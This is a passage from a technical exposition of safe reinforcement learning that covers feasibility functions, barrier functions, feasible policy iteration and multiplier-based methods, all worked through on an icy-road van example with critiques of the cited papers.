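This equation's solution is the smallest achievable value of max_t γᵗh(s_t), the worst discounted margin. The discount multiplies each margin by a positive number, so it cannot change the margin's sign. Fisac's equation mixes the current margin with the future one, so a good margin now can cancel a bad one later. The contraction proof is the same as before, without the (1 − γ)h term.

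A state from which a violation is unavoidable therefore has a positive value, however late the violation. Every feasible state has a value of 0, because the discount shrinks any negative margin towards 0 over time. El-Hajj and colleagues also define a function for reaching a target, which is negative inside the target. Over an infinite horizon, the system can reach the target exactly when the value is less than 0, which is the condition their later proposition gives. Their first description uses "at most 0", which is wrong because states that never reach the target also have a value of 0.

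El-Hajj and colleagues claim that earlier work achieved either a contraction or the correct region, but not both in one Bellman equation. The claim is more plausible for continuous time than in general, since the decay function already had both properties in discrete time. On the icy road, the new equation gives the same values as the decay function (0, 0, 0.9 and 1). But it also accounts for how severe a violation is, so if the cliff had a margin of 2, the ice would have a value of 1.8.

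The new function also has the decay function's practical weakness. A violation of +1 that is n steps away has a value of γⁿ, so an approximation still needs a cut-off. The new function also discards the safety margin of feasible states. Fisac's function gives the depot −2 and the road −1, and a small error in either would not change its sign. Under the new equation both are 0, so any overestimate makes them look infeasible.

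The experiments do not test this weakness much. El-Hajj and colleagues trained a neural network on two simple systems and compared it with a conventional numerical solution. The first system could reach the target from everywhere, so there was no boundary to check. The second was a simulated car that drove at a constant 1 m/s and had to avoid a circular obstacle. Its learned boundary closely matched the numerical one. With the listed settings, the obstacle has a radius of 0.5 metres and the car's tightest turn has a radius of 1 metre. A car heading straight for the obstacle can still avoid it from about 0.62 metres away, so unavoidable collisions are always less than a second off, too soon for discounting to reduce their weight much. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that the exact and discretised equations have unique solutions, but leave open whether training a network on them converges.

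### Barrier functions

Control barrier functions err in the opposite direction: they may reject feasible states, but they never accept infeasible ones. A control barrier function B is positive in every unsafe state. In addition, every state with B(s) ≤ 0 must have an action that leads to a state with

B(s′) ≤ (1 − η) B(s),

where η is between 0 and 1 and not equal to 0. (In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues allow more general functions in place of ηB and demand the inequality in every state. No function can satisfy that at the cliff, where the van cannot leave, and the argument below doesn't need it.) The right-hand side is never positive, so the van can always move to another state with B ≤ 0. These states therefore form a control invariant set, a region that some policy never leaves. Since none of them is unsafe, all are feasible.

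The parameter η limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. If B is −10 now, it must be −9 or below at the next step with η = 0.1, but can be anything up to 0 with η = 1.

On the icy road, the margin h is not a barrier function, because the ice has h = −1 but leads only to a state with h = 1. Setting B to −1 at the depot and the road and to 1 elsewhere gives a barrier function that covers all of S*. Setting it to −1 at the depot alone also gives a barrier function, but leaves out the road. The definition doesn't require the larger region, so the result depends on the designer's choice of B.

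For physical systems, one recipe for this choice is the safety index, which adds multiples of the rates of change of h to h itself. It is useful when an action affects h only with a delay. Braking changes the car's speed at once but its distance only later, so a condition on distance alone comes too late. A linear safety index for the car is

φ = k × speed − distance.

When φ = 0, full braking must be enough to stop φ from rising. Under full braking, φ changes at a rate of speed − 5k, so k must be at least 4 for speeds up to 20 m/s. With k = 4, the car must keep 80 metres away at top speed, although 40 would be enough. A non-linear barrier function, braking distance minus actual distance, removes this extra distance, but finding such a formula requires knowing the dynamics. Yang and colleagues consider this approach best suited to systems with few dimensions and known dynamics, and say that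 in larger systems it remains hard to find a barrier function whose region comes close to S*.

### When transitions are random

With random transitions, a state is feasible if some policy stays safe from it with probability 1. The violation count and the decay function need only one change, an average over next states in place of F*(s′). For the decay function, the equation becomes

F*(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ min_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) F*(s′),

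and F*(s) is the smallest achievable expectation of γ^N. As with a budget of zero, nothing negative can offset a violation, so F*(s) = 0 still means that safety is certain. Averaging does not work for margins with a sign. If the next margin is −2 with probability 0.9 and +1 with probability 0.1, the average is −1.7, which hides the violation. A reachability equation therefore has to use the worst possible next state.

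Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, represent safety with probability 1 using what they call a barrier function, which is different from a control barrier function. They add −∞ to the reward for any unsafe transition. The barrier function is the expected sum of these added terms, so it is 0 if a policy is safe with probability 1 and −∞ otherwise, however unlikely the violation. To avoid multiplying zero by infinity, they define it as the limit as a finite penalty grows without bound. When rewards are bounded, the penalised value of a policy is its ordinary reward value plus its barrier function. An agent can therefore learn which actions are feasible separately from how much reward they bring.

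The optimal barrier function B*(s, a) is 0 if the agent can take action a in state s and still stay safe with probability 1, and −∞ otherwise. A policy that takes only actions with B* = 0 is safe. The learning rule starts with every value at 0. It permanently sets an action's value to −∞ the first time a transition causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already at −∞.

In this form, though, the agent learns from violations. If the van updates the function as it drives, it marks the slide from the ice to the cliff as infeasible after its first fall. On the next trip it drives onto the ice again, marks the move from the road as infeasible, and falls a second time. It learns to turn back only after this second fall.

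Castellano and colleagues link the barrier function to the probability of ever violating the constraint. The barrier function is 0 exactly when this probability is 0. If an episode ends at the first violation, the probability equals the expected number of violations, so it obeys a Bellman equation without a discount.

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, work with the opposite probability, that of staying safe forever. Let p(s) be its largest achievable value from s. Then p(s) = 0 in unsafe states, and in safe states

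p(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) p(s′).

As Li and colleagues note, this equation is generally not a contraction. It even has the solution p = 0 everywhere, which would mean that no state offers any hope of safety. They therefore add a discount. In safe states,

p(s) = (1 − γ) + γ max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) p(s′).

This version is a contraction. Its solution p(s) is the probability that no violation occurs before the task ends, if the task ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. On the icy road, the values are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0. Each is 1 minus the corresponding value of the decay function, and the same holds with random transitions.

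As with a discounted budget, discounting can make a failure that is certain to happen eventually look unlikely. If every step carries an unavoidable 0.1% risk of a violation, the discounted probability of safety is still 91% at γ = 0.99.

Li and colleagues apply these equations to an agent that doesn't know which of several tasks it faces. The state includes the probability the agent assigns to each task, because a position's safety depends on what the agent has learned so far.

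A threshold below 1 can also let risk accumulate when each step is checked separately. Suppose the van has an extra action at the depot that sends it over the cliff with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves it at the depot. Taking this action once and then staying put is safe with probability 0.99. A rule that permits every action with a value of at least 0.99 therefore permits this one at every step, and a van that keeps taking it eventually falls with probability 1. This happens because an action's value is calculated as if the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards, which the rule does not require. Risk cannot accumulate this way with a threshold of exactly 1.

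### When noise leaves no state feasible

Requiring certainty can greatly shrink S*. Suppose the van slips onto the ice with probability 0.01 whenever it tries to return from the road. The road is no longer feasible, and S* contains only the depot. A probability of one in a billion would have the same effect. With probability 0.01, the decay function at the road rises from 0 to only 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0081, so a cut-off of 0.1 would still accept the road. If the van could also slip from the depot onto the road, S* would be empty.

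Gaussian noise is unbounded, so in many models of physical systems every state may have some chance, however small, of a jump into the unsafe region. B* is then −∞ for every state and action, and no policy is feasible. Suppose a drone hovers five standard deviations from a wall, with fresh Gaussian noise in its position at every step. The probability of hitting the wall is about 3 in 10 million per step. At ten steps per second, the drone would hover for about four days on average before the first collision, but its state is infeasible, just like that of a drone about to crash.

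The constraint then no longer separates good policies from bad ones, so the designer has to relax it. The designer can assume a bound on the noise, such as five standard deviations, and find the states that remain safe under every disturbance within it. The guarantee fails whenever the noise exceeds the bound. Alternatively, the designer can limit the probability of a violation over a fixed period. For the drone, the probability of a collision within 10,000 steps is about 0.3%, which is within a limit of 1%.

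## Computing the best value among safe policies

In the icy road example, S* consists of the depot and the road, so the van stays safe as long as it never leaves S*. Many policies keep it there, including parking at the depot forever, which earns nothing. To find the safe policy that earns the most, we need a second Bellman equation for reward.

### The feasible Bellman equation

Let s be a feasible state, and call an action allowed if the next state s′ is also in S*. Every feasible state has at least one allowed action. The feasible Bellman equation is

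V(s) = max over allowed a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ] for every s in S*.

On the icy road the only action this removes from a feasible state is "continue", which leads from the road to the ice. The equations are

V(depot) = max{ 0.9 V(depot), 1 + 0.9 V(road) }

V(road) = 0.9 V(depot).

If departing is the better choice, V(depot) = 1 + 0.81 V(depot), so V(depot) = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26 and V(road) ≈ 4.74. Staying for one step first would give 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74 at the depot, so departing is better. The best safe policy is to drive back and forth between the depot and the road.

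Without the constraint, the van would depart, continue and slide over the cliff, earning 1 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 5 = 7.75 from the depot and 7.5 from the road. The safety constraint therefore lowers the value at the depot by about 2.49.

The equation does not rule out any safe policy, with or without memory. If a policy keeps the system safe forever from s, and the first step leads to s′, then the rest of the policy keeps the system safe from s′. So s′ is feasible by definition, and the first action was allowed. The same argument applies at every later step. Conversely, a policy that takes only allowed actions is safe, because it never leaves S* and every state in S* satisfies the constraint.

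The right-hand side is a contraction on S*. The argument for an ordinary MDP carries over because the allowed actions do not depend on the guess for V and every next state lies in S*. The equation therefore has exactly one solution on S*, and value iteration converges to it from any guess.

Yang and colleagues define the feasible Bellman operator on all states by leaving V unchanged wherever s is infeasible, so any values satisfy the equation outside S*. For example, the ice could have a value of 5, 0 or −1,000. The van collects a reward of 5 on its way over the edge, but 5 is not the best value among safe policies, because no policy is safe when the van starts on the ice.

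### One policy for every feasible state

Here, whether an action is allowed depends only on the current state, so deleting the infeasible states and the disallowed actions leaves an ordinary MDP. Choosing a maximising action in each remaining state gives a deterministic policy that is optimal from every feasible state. Computing it requires no multiplier or starting distribution. Under a cost budget, by contrast, the best policy can depend on where the system started, as Haviv's example showed.

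Yang and colleagues require the final policy to be safe from all of S*, but this requirement never lowers the best achievable reward. If a policy is safe from the depot, we can replace its actions in the feasible states it never visits with allowed ones. The new policy behaves the same from the depot and is safe from every feasible state.

Their optimal policy must also attain the best feasibility function F* outside S*. Maximising reward inside S* and minimising the feasibility function outside it therefore gives a complete policy. On the icy road, the ice and the cliff have only one action each, so there is nothing to choose in those states.

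### Feasible policy iteration

All this assumes that S* is already known. Yang and colleagues proposed an algorithm, first posted in 2023, that finds S* and the best value together. It extends policy iteration, which computes the value of the current policy exactly and then switches to the best-looking action in each state. Their version, feasible policy iteration, keeps track of the current policy's feasible region as well. Write S^π for the region of policy π. Each round has four steps:

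1. Evaluate the reward. Solve the Bellman equation of π for its value V^π.
2. Identify the region. Solve for the feasibility function F^π; the states where it is at most zero form S^π.
3. Improve the reward inside the region. In each state of S^π, choose the action with the highest r(s, a) + γ V^π(s′) among those whose next state is also in S^π.
4. Reduce the feasibility function outside. In every other state, choose the action that minimises the right-hand side of the risky Bellman equation, computed with F^π.

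In step 3, the actions must lead back into S^π, the current policy's region, because S* is still unknown. Yang and colleagues replace any negative values of F^π with zero, which doesn't change the region, so F^π is zero inside it.

In a finite model, the first step requires solving a system of linear equations, one per state. The second step is just as easy for the violation count and the decay function, because their equations are also linear once the policy is fixed. With either function, step 4 chooses the next state with the lowest F^π, at least in states that do not already violate the constraint.

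### The icy road, round by round

Suppose the van starts with the policy "stay at the depot, continue on the road". The table uses the decay function.

| Policy | At the depot | On the road | V^π at depot, road | F^π at depot, road | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | stay | continue | 0, 7.5 | 0, 0.81 | depot |
| After update 1 | stay | return | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | depot, road |
| After update 2 | depart | return | 5.26, 4.74 | 0, 0 | depot, road |

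At the first update, departing appears to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.75. Ordinary policy iteration would switch to departing, and the van would drive off the cliff. In this method, the van has to stay at the depot because the road is outside the region. On the road, the update ignores reward and compares feasibility values, which are 0 for the depot and 0.9 for the ice, so the policy there changes from "continue" to "return".

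That adds the road to the region. At the second update, the van may depart, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, while staying is worth 0. On the road, returning is still the only allowed action. The resulting policy is optimal, and a third update changes nothing.

The value of the road falls from 7.5 to 0 at the first update. This drop is correct, because the 7.5 came from going over the cliff. It doesn't violate the guarantee that value never falls, which covers only states that were already in the region.

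The algorithm can also start from an empty region. Under the initial policy "depart, continue", the cliff is three steps from the depot and two from the road, so F^π is 0.729 at the depot and 0.81 on the road. From either state, the depot is the next state with the lowest F^π, so the first update gives "stay, return", whose region is all of S*. The second update gives the optimal policy.

### Why no update makes things worse

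Let π be the current policy and π′ the next one. The region never shrinks because of step 3. From any state in S^π, policy π′ moves to a state in S^π. All of these states are safe, so π′ stays safe forever from each of them. Hence S^π′ contains S^π.

A stronger statement holds for the feasibility function: it never rises in any state. Let R^π′ be the operator whose fixed point is F^π′. Outside the region, π′ minimises the right-hand side, so R^π′F^π is at most R^πF^π, which equals F^π. Inside, both are zero. So

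R^π′F^π ≤ F^π in every state.

R^π′ preserves order, so applying it repeatedly gives a sequence that never increases. The sequence converges to F^π′, and therefore F^π′ ≤ F^π.

The argument for reward is similar, but it holds only on S^π. Policy π itself stays in S^π, so its own action is among those that step 3 compares. The chosen action is at least as good:

r(s, π′(s)) + γ V^π(s′) ≥ V^π(s) for every s in S^π,

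where s′ is the next state under π′. That state is again in S^π, so the inequality applies there too. Substituting it into itself repeatedly builds up the whole reward stream of π′ on the right path, and in the limit V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s). If π′ could leave S^π, the argument would break at the first state outside.

The region need not grow at every update. Suppose a policy could loop safely between two states, but the current policy crashes after five steps from the first and after one step from the second. The first update changes the action in the second state to move to the first, which delays the crash from the second state to the sixth step. It keeps the old action in the first state because it uses the previous policy's values, under which the second state is worse. Both states enter the region only at the next update, which closes the loop by changing the action in the first state to move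 to the second.

But the algorithm cannot stall before it finds S*. The argument above also gives F^π′ ≤ R*F^π ≤ F^π, where R* is the right-hand side of the risky Bellman equation. If an update leaves the feasibility function unchanged, both inequalities are equalities, so F^π solves the risky Bellman equation, whose only solution is F*.

### Two rates of convergence

Yang and colleagues also prove how fast the algorithm converges. Let π_k be the policy after k updates, with feasibility function F_k, value V_k and region S_k. For feasibility, the bound covers all states and the true optimum:

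max_s [ F_k(s) − F*(s) ] ≤ γᵏ max_s [ F_0(s) − F*(s) ].

The proof applies the inequality F_1 ≤ R*F_0 once per update. Since R* preserves order, F_2 ≤ R*F_1 ≤ (R*)²F_0, and in general F_k ≤ (R*)ᵏF_0. Each application of R* shrinks a function's distance to F* by a factor of γ.

The bound on reward is narrower. Let V*_0 be the best value among policies that never leave the starting region S_0. Then

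max over s in S_0 of max{ 0, V*_0(s) − V_k(s) } ≤ γᵏ max over s in S_0 of [ V*_0(s) − V_0(s) ].

So the bound compares V_k with V*_0, the optimum restricted to the starting region, and only at states in that region. It includes the inner maximum with 0 because V_k can exceed V*_0 once the region has grown.

For the proof, let T_k be the restricted feasible Bellman operator, which maximises over actions that stay in S_k and leaves V unchanged outside S_k. It is a contraction on S_k by the same argument as before. Each update satisfies V_{k+1} ≥ T_kV_k on S_k. A larger region can only add allowed actions, so T_1 gives at least as much as T_0 on S_0. Therefore

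V_2 ≥ T_1V_1 ≥ T_0V_1 ≥ (T_0)²V_0 on S_0,

and so on for later updates. The repeated application of T_0 converges to V*_0 at rate γ.

The proof works because the region only grows. Changes in safety during learning are harder to handle in general. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) combine reward and safety in one value. The operator for this value contracts while the safety value is held fixed, but they cannot guarantee a contraction once the safety value changes with the policy.

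On the icy road, the reward bound is almost uninformative at first. The starting region is the depot, where staying is the only action that doesn't leave the region, so V*_0 and V_0 are both 0. The bound is then 0 ≤ 0, although the true optimum is 5.26. Yang and colleagues point out that any policy in the sequence can serve as the starting point. If we count from the first update, the region is all of S* and the restricted optimum is V*, so the bound becomes 5.26 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ after k updates in total.

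They then argue that the region should quickly approach S* because F_k converges geometrically. This doesn't quite follow, since at γ = 0.9 a state from which the current policy crashes after 30 steps has a decay value of only 0.04 but is still outside the region. In a finite model, though, the decay function does limit the number of updates needed. With n states, a deterministic policy that ever violates the constraint does so within n − 1 steps, since otherwise it would repeat a state and loop forever. Any state outside the policy's region therefore has a decay value of at least γⁿ⁻¹. After n updates, every state in S* has a value of at most γⁿ, which is smaller, so it must be in the region. From then on, the reward bound applies to the true optimum V*.

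This bound is much tighter than the one from counting policies, which also proves that the algorithm stops. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are about 10³⁰ deterministic policies, but the region is complete after at most 100 updates.

### Finding S* first

The alternative is to compute S* completely before considering reward, which is probably the simplest choice for a small known model. We find S* by repeated deletion, remove the disallowed actions, and run ordinary value iteration. On the icy road, value iteration from zero is guaranteed to be within 0.01 of the correct values after 60 rounds, although its action at the depot is already correct after the first. The error bound is relative to V* from the first round, so no restricted optimum is involved.

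Several methods have this two-stage form. *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (2019) first solves a decision process with a danger function in place of the reward, to find the policy with the least threat. It then maximises reward in a second process that permits only safe actions in states that have them and prescribes the least dangerous action in states that don't. Any baseline policy whose threat is below the threshold gives a usable set of safe policies, but the one with the least threat gives the largest set.

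A shield is a list of permitted actions that blocks all others. The algorithm in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) starts by permitting every action, removes an action when its risk exceeds a threshold, and restarts value iteration with the remaining actions. The paper's main result is that the final shield retains the maximal set of safe policies. This corresponds to the proof above that the feasible Bellman equation excludes no safe behaviour.

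Yang and colleagues consider waiting for the feasibility function to converge before optimising reward too computationally inefficient to be practical. This is not very convincing for a small known model, because deleting states takes little computation, while feasible policy iteration solves two sets of linear equations in every round.

A better argument for feasible policy iteration is that its partial results are safe to use. Deletion starts with too many states and removes the infeasible ones, so a partly finished set can still include the ice. Feasible policy iteration approaches S* from the inside, and its region contains only states from which the current policy is safe. Stopping early therefore lowers the reward but keeps the system safe, as long as it starts in the region. The difference matters most when an agent learns from data and neither computation ever finishes exactly.

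### Random transitions and the barrier decomposition

Feasible policy iteration assumes that each action has one known outcome. If outcomes are random, an action is allowed only if every possible next state is in S*, and the feasible Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over allowed a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Castellano and co-authors arrive at this problem from a different direction, by adding −∞ to the reward for any unsafe transition. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, give the most complete account. Write V̄^π for the value of a policy with this penalty and H^π for its barrier function. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, then

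V̄^π(s) = V^π(s) + H^π(s).

If π is safe from s with probability 1, then H^π(s) = 0 and V̄^π(s) = V^π(s). Otherwise, V̄^π(s) and H^π(s) are both −∞, while V^π(s) is finite. So wherever a safe policy exists, maximising V̄^π without constraints has the same solution as maximising V^π among safe policies.

The published theorem has the penalised value on both sides, V̄^π = V̄^π + H^π, which is true for the same reason. This form matches the learning rule in *Assured RL*, which stores a penalised value for each action and adds the barrier value to it at every update. Once an action's barrier value is −∞, its stored value is −∞ too, and the agent never chooses it again.

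The same decomposition holds for state-action pairs. An action is allowed exactly when its best barrier value B*(s, a) is 0, and restricting the maximum to allowed actions gives the feasible Bellman equation for random transitions. For the original icy road, B* is 0 for staying, departing and returning, and −∞ for continuing and sliding.

B* has a Bellman equation that contains no rewards:

B*(s, a) = E[ log(1 − D) + max_a′ B*(s′, a′) ].

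Here D is 1 on an unsafe transition and 0 otherwise, so log(1 − D) is −∞ or 0. The equation is undiscounted, and assigning −∞ to every action also solves it, so the calculation has to start from 0.

A large enough finite penalty would often have the same effect as the infinite barrier, but the designer would have to work out how large it must be. On the icy road, a single penalty of more than 2.76 for the fall is enough to make the van turn back. If, as before, the van slips onto the ice with probability 0.01 when it tries to return, one round trip earns about 1.04 in reward and adds only a hundredth of the penalty in expectation, so the penalty would have to exceed 104 to keep the van at the depot. With a slip probability of one in a million, it would have to be around a million.

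Requiring safety with probability 1 can greatly reduce the best achievable value. With the 1% slip, S* shrinks to the depot, and the best safe value there is 0 instead of 5.26. A van that kept departing and returning would earn about 5.25, but it would eventually fall with probability 1, after 100 trips on average.

Castellano and colleagues prove that an agent can identify every unsafe state-action pair in finite expected time. Their algorithm uses a simulator and samples uniformly from the pairs it has not yet ruled out. If every possible outcome has probability at least ρ, the expected number of samples is at most

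(L + 1) (SA/ρ) ln(SA + 1),

where L is the lag, the most steps that can pass between an unsafe action and the first chance to observe damage. With 100 state-action pairs, ρ = 0.1 and L = 4, the bound is about 23,000. They admit that it is loose. Reward values, by contrast, generally converge only in the limit, because an estimate of an average can always improve, whereas one observed accident settles for good that an action is unsafe.

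In practice, an agent that doesn't know ρ cannot tell when it has finished learning, since an action with no accidents so far may still be unsafe. The agent also has to cause damage in order to learn. Castellano and colleagues reduce this damage by ending an episode as soon as the agent enters a state where it has already ruled out every action. In a simulator, the van would then fall once and its second trip would end on the ice, but a real van could not end its trip there.

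In a finite deterministic model, the barrier and the feasibility function permit the same actions. Outside S*, however, B* is −∞ for every action, while the feasibility function can still rank actions, for example by how long they delay the violation.

If designers would rather accept a small probability of harm than give up the road, the allowed actions no longer depend on the current state alone. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first computes an upper bound on the least probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It needs an upper bound because value iteration from zero approaches this probability from below, so stopping early would understate the risk. The method then adds a safety level between 0 and 1 to each state, much like adding the remaining budget, and learns a policy for the enlarged model. The safety level limits the risk the agent may still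 take.

Other methods aim to protect the agent against an adversary or the worst possible disturbance. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, replace S* with the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbance does. Within the states that the current safety policy can keep safe in this way, the safety constraint again becomes a list of allowed actions in each state, which leaves an unconstrained game between the agent and its adversary. They use two policies. The safety policy tries to stay as far from violation as possible, while the task policy maximises reward inside the safety policy's region and copies the safety policy outside it. Improving the safety policy therefore never requires trading safety against reward, even in states where the task policy is already safe.

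### What the method assumes

Yang and colleagues prove their results for finite deterministic models. The monotonicity proofs also work for random transitions if "safe" means safe with probability 1, the feasibility function averages over next states, and "the next state" is replaced by "every possible next state". But noise can make S* very small or empty, leaving little reward to maximise. In continuous spaces, the algorithm has to approximate its tables with functions, and exact claims such as F^π(s) = 0 no longer have the same meaning.

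The assumption that safety ranks strictly above reward is more debatable. No reward justifies any risk inside S*, and reward doesn't count outside it. Suppose the van could brake on the ice, which would earn nothing and delay the fall by one step. With the decay function, the algorithm would brake even if sliding earned five million. Li and colleagues consider it meaningless to pursue reward once a violation is inevitable. That is reasonable for a collision, but less so for a limit that a system can exceed briefly without much harm.

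The choice of feasibility function matters outside S*, although it does not affect the best policy inside it. For example, a cold store that starts one degree too warm is infeasible by definition, because its current state violates the constraint, even if it could be back within its limits after one step. The decay function is 1 there whatever the controller does, so it does not reward cooling the store. The violation count is 1 if the temperature recovers at once and stays in range, and up to 10 at γ = 0.9 if it never does. The violation count, or another function that rewards recovery, is therefore the better choice when the system is expected to start outside its limits.

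Requiring the policy to be safe from every state in S* does not reduce the reward when the tables are exact, and allowing a larger region can increase it. From the depot, the best value is 0 for a van that may use only the depot and 5.26 for one that may also use the road. But the requirement does add computation, because the equation must be solved for every feasible state. If the starting state is known, it is enough to solve the equation on the states that allowed actions can reach from there, because the system cannot leave that set without taking a disallowed action. This can save a lot of computation when the set is small, but the policy then gives no useful action for feasible states outside it, where the system might end up after a disturbance that the model left out.

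## Learning feasibility and value together from data

Feasible policy iteration is safe to stop at any round because it solves exactly for the current policy's feasible region before changing the policy. An agent that learns from data cannot solve for this region exactly, because it has a limited store of past transitions, many from older policies, and its neural networks move only slightly towards their targets at each update. The policy changes again before the networks fit its region.

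Optimistic errors in the estimated feasible region cause accidents, but they tend to be corrected sooner than pessimistic ones. If the estimate wrongly includes the ice, the van will eventually drive onto it, fall, and collect data that correct the mistake. If the estimate wrongly excludes the road, the van stays at the depot and never collects the data that would correct it. In a simulator, starting training episodes from many different states helps correct pessimistic errors.

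### A multiplier for every state

A limit on the average cost over starting states lets a policy be unsafe from some of them if it is safe enough from the rest. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, instead require V_c(s) ≤ d separately at every starting state where some policy can achieve it. Each state then needs its own multiplier, so they train a network λ(s) alongside the policy and the critics. The agent does not know in advance which states are feasible, so the Lagrangian includes them all:

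L(π, λ) = E[ V_r(s) − λ(s)(V_c(s) − d) ], averaged over starting states s.

Training updates the policy network by gradient ascent on L and the multiplier network by gradient descent on L. At a single state, the multiplier update is dual descent using that state's cost value V_c(s).

On the icy road, let the cost be the discounted violation count and the budget d = 0. Suppose the van is equally likely to start in any state, the step size is 0.01, and the van switches to the best policy for the current multipliers after every update. At first, that policy drives the van over the cliff.

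| Starting state | Cost value of the first policy | λ after 5 updates | λ after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 7.29 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Road | 8.1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Ice | 9 | 0.45 | 90 |
| Cliff | 10 | 0.50 | 100 |

After the fifth update, the penalties are large enough to make the van turn back at the road. The cost from the depot and the road drops to 0, so their multipliers stop rising. From the ice, every policy has a cost value of 9 against a budget of 0, so the multiplier there rises by 0.09 at every update, without limit. Ma and colleagues use this growth to detect infeasible states, with a chosen threshold in place of infinity. But after five updates the multipliers at the road and the ice are almost the same, so the method can distinguish the two states only after the policy has become safe.

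Ma and colleagues interpret a multiplier of zero as a sign that the state is inside the feasible region, and a finite positive multiplier as a sign that it is on the boundary. This interpretation fails when the budget is zero, because no cost value can be below the budget and so no multiplier ever decreases. The depot's multiplier of 0.36 shows only that an early policy was unsafe there.

They also claim that limits at each state give at least as much reward as a limit on the average. They cannot give more if every starting state is feasible, because the average limit then allows every policy that the stricter one does. They state in another theorem that a policy meeting the limit at each state also meets it on average. They found fewer violations and higher average rewards in their experiments than with earlier methods, but when every starting state is feasible, any extra reward must come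 from better optimisation rather than a higher optimum.

### Constraining the worst margin

Yu and colleagues keep the multiplier network but replace the cost value with the worst future margin F^π(s), so the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[ V_r(s) − λ(s) F^π(s) ].

The method caps the multiplier λ(s) at a large number λ_max. At infeasible states, the multiplier reaches this cap, and the policy there mostly ignores reward and serves mainly to reduce the worst violation. As λ_max grows, the solution approaches that of the intended problem, which is to maximise reward from feasible starting states and minimise the worst violation from the others.

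The safety critic learns F from the right-hand side of Fisac's discounted equation, with the current policy's action in place of the best one, so it has the same optimistic bias. The critics have the largest step sizes, the policy smaller ones, and the multiplier the smallest. The ratio of each smaller step size to the next larger one goes to zero during training, so each part has time to adjust to the slower ones. For finite models, Yu and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum. If the starting states cover S*, any policy that meets the constraints is safe when started from any state in S*.

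A signed margin allows a multiplier to fall again once the policy is safe, but this can bring back the oscillation of dual descent. Suppose the van starts on the road. Going over the cliff earns 7.5 and has a worst margin of +1, while driving back and forth between the road and the depot earns 4.74 and has a worst margin of −1. The penalised values are 7.5 − λ and 4.74 + λ, which are equal at λ = 1.38. The van goes over the cliff when λ is below 1.38, which makes λ rise until the van turns back and λ falls again. The multiplier could settle with the safe policy only at λ = 0, because that policy's worst margin is below zero, but at λ = 0 going over the cliff has the higher value.

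The convergence theorem assumes that values change smoothly with the action, so it does not apply to this example, where the van has only two actions. Replacing F with max{F, 0} would prevent the oscillation. The safe policy would then have a penalty of 0, and any λ above 2.76 would keep the van away from the cliff.

### Feasible policy iteration with networks

Yang and colleagues avoid multipliers altogether. They combine feasible policy iteration with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored transitions and adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Besides a policy network and two reward critics, the agent trains a network G(s, a) that estimates the decay function after action a in state s. Its target is

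y = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ G(s′, a′),

where the current policy chooses a′. On the icy road, this gives 0.9 for sliding and 0.81 for continuing. (Yang and colleagues describe G as the value of the next state, which would make these 1 and 0.9, but the target they print includes one more step.)

The output of G always lies between 0 and 1, and the training loss is the cross-entropy

−y ln G − (1 − y) ln(1 − G).

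This loss matters for safety because it corrects confident mistakes quickly. Suppose the network gives sliding a value of 0.001 instead of 0.9. With squared error, the gradient at the input to the output unit would be about 500 times smaller, so the network would take much longer to learn that sliding is dangerous.

The agent treats an action as feasible if G is below a cut-off of p = 0.1. Among those actions, the policy network maximises

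Q(s, a) + (1/t) ln( p − G(s, a) )

plus the entropy bonus, where Q is the smaller of the two reward critics' estimates. The logarithm is a barrier that falls to −∞ as G approaches 0.1. At t = 1, an action with G = 0.099 has to be worth 4.6 more in reward than one with G = 0. The weight t starts at 1 and grows by 10% every 10,000 training steps. After 500,000 steps it is 117, and the required difference is only 0.04. The policy loss also includes G itself, which pushes the policy towards safer actions where it is outside the region.

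Yang and colleagues chose the barrier because its intermediate solutions are feasible for any t, and they argue that this preserves the growth of the region. The argument holds if G is accurate and the optimiser stays on the feasible side of the barrier. But changing a network's parameters changes its actions in many states at once, so improving the policy in one state can make it unsafe in another. The theorems for finite deterministic models do not cover the neural version, because they assume that the agent evaluates every policy exactly and updates each state separately.

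### One value for reward and safety

In October 2026, Rao and colleagues proposed a single value that combines reward with safety. Their margin is positive in safe states, so write g(s) = −h(s). Leaving out disturbances, the safety value of the current policy π is

Y(s, a) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), E[ Y(s′, π(s′)) ] },

and the joint value is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r(s, a), g(s) } + γ min{ r(s, a) + E[ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ], Y(s, a) }.

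In every state, π takes the action with the highest Q. The full version adds an adversary that sees the agent's action and then picks the most harmful disturbance, so each maximum over actions contains a minimum over disturbances.

If the margins are so large that they are never the minimum, the right-hand side of the second equation simplifies to r + γ E[max Q], as in an ordinary MDP. If an action makes a violation unavoidable, its negative safety value limits Q. On the icy road, continuing has Y = −0.62 and Q = −0.46, despite its reward of 3. Returning has Q = 0.90, so the van turns back.

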